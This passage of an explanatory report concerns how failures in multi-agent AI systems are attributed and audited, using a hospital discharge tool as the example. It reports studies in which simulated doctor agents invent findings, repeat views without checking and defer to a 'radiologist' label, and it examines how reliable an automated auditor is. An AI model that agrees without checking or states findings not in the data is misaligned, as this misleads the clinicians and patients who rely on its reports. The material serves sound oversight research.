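### Disagreement among experts

People also disagree about where a run went wrong. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) hired three experts to examine the records of 289 runs independently. For every step, each expert marked whether it had helped cause the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done. The experts disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. Some disagreements came from different ideas of a sensible approach. For example, one expert thought the system should have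 searched the web first, while another thought it was acceptable to start by writing code.

In TraceElephant, annotators agreed more about which part of the system failed than about which step. Their independent labels scored 0.72 for the part and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. They settled uncertain cases by discussion. A benchmark that accepts only one answer will therefore count some reasonable answers as mistakes.

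In and colleagues go further and conclude that language models' low scores mainly reflect the benchmarks' assumption that each failure has a single cause. When the researchers let models answer several times, the answers covered many of the steps the experts had chosen. Several guesses are more likely than one to include a correct step, but an auditor could still use a short list of suspect steps, because three steps take much less time to check than thirty. The researchers suggest ranking steps by how many experts blame them and starting with those that all the experts blame.

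If an audit leads to a dispute, and one company supplied the tool that searches old notes while another supplied the model that summarises them, each can point to a defensible rule under which the other was at fault. The hospital would do better to agree in advance which part must reject outdated notes than to rely on the record to settle the dispute.

### Always blaming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif studied AI agents that handled simulated airline and retail customers. They found that always naming the last step, without using the record at all, was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures, depending on the set of runs. Most of these failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up or handed the customer to a human with the task unfinished. No particular action had made success impossible in these cases, so by convention the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up,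 which is nearly always at the end.

The researchers then replayed the runs to look for an action after which the correct result was out of reach. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one. For those 66, always naming the last step as that action did little better than chance. The researchers recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position alone. By this measure, the methods they tested added nothing for failures in which the agent gave up, but several published systems still clearly beat the best such rule on other sets of runs.

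Some diagnostic methods deliberately use a step's position in the run to locate errors. *StepFinder* trains a small network that adjusts each step's error score partly by position. This is reasonable if errors in the hospital's own system tend to occur at similar points. If they don't, the method may score well on a benchmark but repeatedly attribute errors to the wrong part of the discharge tool.

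Omissions are a particular problem in care. Suppose the tool never established whether Mrs Hale's daughter can still come when she has no lift. Every sentence in the record might be accurate, and every part of the system might have handled its input properly. An auditor would have to know what a good assessment covers to notice the missing question. The best-parts system that Bedi and colleagues tested often failed because it stopped ordering tests too early, and a record has no entry for a test that nobody ordered.

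### Whether splitting a system makes faults easier to find

These accuracy figures do not show that a modular system is easier to diagnose than a single agent doing the same work. Su and colleagues left single-agent runs out of their Who&When Pro test because, they say, attribution for them is "nearly saturated", meaning that methods already get almost all of them right. If they are right, splitting the work among several agents might make failures harder to attribute.

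They give no figures for this, and it may be true only of naming the responsible agent, since a single-agent run has only one agent to blame. Finding the faulty step is a fairer comparison, and results from the two papers cast doubt on saturation for that task. Deng and colleagues used 300 Who&When Pro runs, 89 of them from multi-agent systems. The other 211 came from three systems that the team excluded when scoring the responsible agent, apparently because each has only one agent. Qwen3.8-Max, reading each record in one go, found the right step in 71.7% of all 300 runs. Su and colleagues report 72.4% for the same model on 1,750 multi-agent runs.

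If the model had been right on 95% of the single-agent runs and 72% of the others, its overall score should have been about

(211 × 0.95 + 89 × 0.72) ÷ 300 = 88%

The actual 71.7% implies that it found the right step in about 71% of the single-agent runs. The same calculation gives about 67% for DeepSeek's model and 77% for GLM, although the two teams used slightly different versions of both models. The teams also used different samples and instructions, so these are rough estimates, but all three are well below 100%.

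TraceElephant also includes one single-agent system, SWE-Agent, which fixes software. With full records, the diagnosing software found the right part in 63.6% of SWE-Agent's 44 failures and the right step in 29.6%, compared with about 67% and 31% for the two multi-agent systems. These differences are small for so few failures. The systems also did different tasks, and Chen and colleagues treated SWE-Agent's planning and tool-use modules as separate parts, so even the single agent was modular in a sense.

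There is no good evidence yet that dividing a system among agents makes its faults easier or harder to find. A proper test would have the same model do the same tasks with and without the division.

### Simulated doctors who agree without checking

The best medical evidence comes from studying systems like Microsoft's panel of doctors, in which language models play specialists who discuss a case. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, tested six such systems on six sets of medical questions, three of which included images. They ran each system with four language models for each type of question, for 14,400 cases in all. Their method, MedAgentAudit, examines the discussion at fixed points without changing it.

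To decide what to look for, the researchers studied 720 records and described ten recurring failures. Two clinical experts then labelled 360 other records and found no further kinds. An automated auditor checked all 14,400 cases for the ten failures:

| Stage | Failure | Share of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the case | An agent states a finding that is not in the text or image | 16.63% |
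| | An agent answers without using the image or other input the question requires | 4.59% |
| Discussion | The system assigns a specialty that does not suit the question | 22.71% |
| | An agent in a specialist role makes only general comments | 42.73% |
| | Agents repeat their initial views instead of re-examining the case | 98.42% |
| | Agents leave a contradiction unresolved | 9.33% |
| Decision | The system overrules a correct minority | 5.11% |
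| | The system follows an agent because of its role (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| | The system merges incompatible arguments for the same answer | 5.48% |
| | The system changes its answer between rounds although the case has not changed | 18.53% |

(The shares for unsuitable specialties and changed answers cover only the systems and cases where these failures could occur.)

People could read every message in these discussions, but the messages often misled them about how thoroughly the agents had checked the case. In one discussion, an agent looking at a photograph of a specimen chose the right answer but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp. The other agents adopted this description, and all of them ended up agreeing on a wrong answer. An auditor who read only the discussion would find a consistent account of a surgical scene, and would need to look at the photograph to see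 the mistake.

In another case, about a CT scan of the pelvis, two specialist agents stuck to one answer, but the system chose a different one because it came from the agent labelled as the radiologist. The label doesn't give a language model a radiologist's training. In a third case, three agents agreed on an answer while using incompatible rules for staging cancer in the lymph nodes, and the agent that wrote the conclusion treated this as a difference in terminology.

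Zhu and colleagues trace many of the serious errors to hand-offs between agents. When one agent's claim enters another's input, it becomes harder to tell where the claim came from, and later agents may respond to the discussion instead of the patient's data. The same could happen with the discharge tool. If a risk assessment and a care plan both copied "daily visits" from a summary, the three documents would look like separate sources that agree.

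Because agents repeated opinions in 98.42% of cases, agreement in these discussions is weak evidence of independent checking. Repetition is also too common to help decide which cases to examine. However, an agent that repeats a correct opinion does no harm, and the study doesn't show that repetition caused wrong answers at anything like that rate.

Authority bias became more common in longer discussions, rising from 35.30% the first time the system combined the agents' views to 68.75% the third time. Longer discussion may have encouraged it, but the cases that reached a third round were probably the ones the agents found hardest to agree on.

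The study has other limits. Its questions came from benchmarks, so the systems did not have to handle new test results, a patient's preferences or a busy ward. The researchers also did not examine systems that order tests or use live health records. The six systems had mixed accuracy compared with single models, and many did worse when the single model was already good.

Still, a single model's short answer would have given the researchers less to examine. They could identify overruled minority opinions and incompatible arguments because the systems had recorded them. Zhu and colleagues advise clinicians to compare each agent's stated findings with the original case and to look at the votes and dissenting opinions before accepting a unanimous answer. This is sensible, but a clinician who does all of it may take longer than one who just assesses the patient. An auditor checking a sample of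 cases has more time for it.

### How far to trust an automated auditor

The 14,400 discussions were too many for people to read closely, so the percentages in MedAgentAudit depend on its automated auditor. Three medical experts checked the auditor on 400 cases, and the researchers took their majority view as correct. On average across the ten types of failure, the auditor flagged 96.5% of the failures the experts saw (its sensitivity) and left 80.8% of the cases without the failure unflagged (its specificity).

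Even with these figures, the auditor could produce mostly false alarms for a rare failure. If a failure affects 5% of cases, about the rate for overruling a correct minority, then 50 of every 1,000 cases have it and the auditor flags 48 of them. It also flags 19.2% of the other 950, or 182 cases. Only 48 of the 230 flags, about one in five, are correct.

That calculation assumes the two figures would hold for cases in general, and they probably wouldn't. For each type of failure, the researchers chose 20 cases that the auditor had flagged and 20 that it hadn't. Half the test cases therefore carried a flag, far more than normal for a rare failure, and this distorts both sensitivity and specificity. A sample chosen this way is better for estimating how often each verdict is right. The experts agreed with 152 of the 200 flags (76%) and 194 of the 200 clean verdicts (97%).

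Starting from those percentages gives a very different picture. The right-hand column below assumes that the auditor flags 5% of cases and that the percentages hold for the failure in question:

| In 1,000 cases | If sensitivity and specificity hold | If 76% of flags and 97% of clean verdicts are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cases with the failure | 50 | 67 |
| Cases flagged | 230 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 48 (21%) | 38 (76%) |
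| Failures missed | 2 | 29 |

In the middle column, staff waste time on false alarms but miss almost no failures. In the right-hand column, most flags are worth following up, but the auditor misses more than 40% of the failures. The right-hand column better fits how the researchers chose their sample, but it is still uncertain because the estimate of missed failures is based on only six cases spread over ten types of failure.

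A hospital would need to know which of these problems it had before relying on such a tool. It could have clinicians review a random sample of cases without seeing the auditor's verdicts. If a failure occurs in 5% of cases, a sample of 400 would include about 20 examples, which is enough to tell whether the auditor catches nearly all of them or only about half.

Clinicians won't always agree on the right verdict either. The three experts' agreement scored 0.631, where 1 would be perfect. The auditor was good at detecting an unsuitable specialty, which it could check against the question, but worse at detecting invented findings. That weakness matters for care records, because a false statement about a patient is one of the errors an auditor most needs to catch.

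### The missing comparison with human auditors

No published experiment seems to have had human auditors look for planted faults in both a modular care system and a single-model one. The closest test used a language model as the auditor. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), researchers planted flaws in models that used details such as age, drowsiness and blood pressure to predict either death or the combined outcome of death or dependency. The language model was not told what the flaws were and could only submit queries and examine the predictions.

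In eight of the models, the researchers had reversed the effect of one input, so that a factor that should raise the risk lowered it, or vice versa. An ordinary audit script found all eight reversals. The language model found seven of them in all three attempts and missed the other every time. The reversal it missed made the smallest change of the eight, altering the odds of death by a factor of about 1.8 on average. One of those it found affected only 1% of patients but changed their odds by a factor of about 47.

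The language model did this without logs or readable hand-offs. When a prediction model has a modest number of inputs, an auditor can change one at a time and watch the output, so records of the intermediate steps may add little. A discharge tool that works from a 20-minute conversation is harder to test this way, because an auditor can't try every way of phrasing a fact such as that a daughter visits on Sundays. If modular records help auditors, they probably do so with systems of this kind.

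Researchers could extend the planted-fault test described earlier to three versions of the discharge tool, all built on the same language model:

- a modular version that stores every hand-off
- a single-prompt version that stores only its inputs and final plan
- a single-prompt version that also links each statement in the plan to a line in the transcript or notes.

The third version would help show whether any benefit came from dividing the system or only from citing sources, which a system with a single prompt can also do.

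The researchers would put the same faults into the plans from all three versions, such as an outdated fact about help at home, a dropped "not" or a missed sedative. They would mix these with correct plans, so that an auditor who objected to everything would do badly. They would randomly assign nurses and professional auditors to one version each, with the same time limit. Auditors of a single-prompt version could not name a faulty part, so every auditor should instead say which fact was wrong, where it came from and what they would change.

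If auditors found half the faults with one version and 70% with another, the experiment would need about 93 faulty plans per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more plans if each auditor examined several, since one unusually careful auditor could affect many of the results. The researchers should also include some errors that the versions made on their own. Planted faults have known answers, but they may be easier to spot than a real tool's mistakes, and a modular system can make mistakes in the hand-offs between its modules, which a single model doesn't have.
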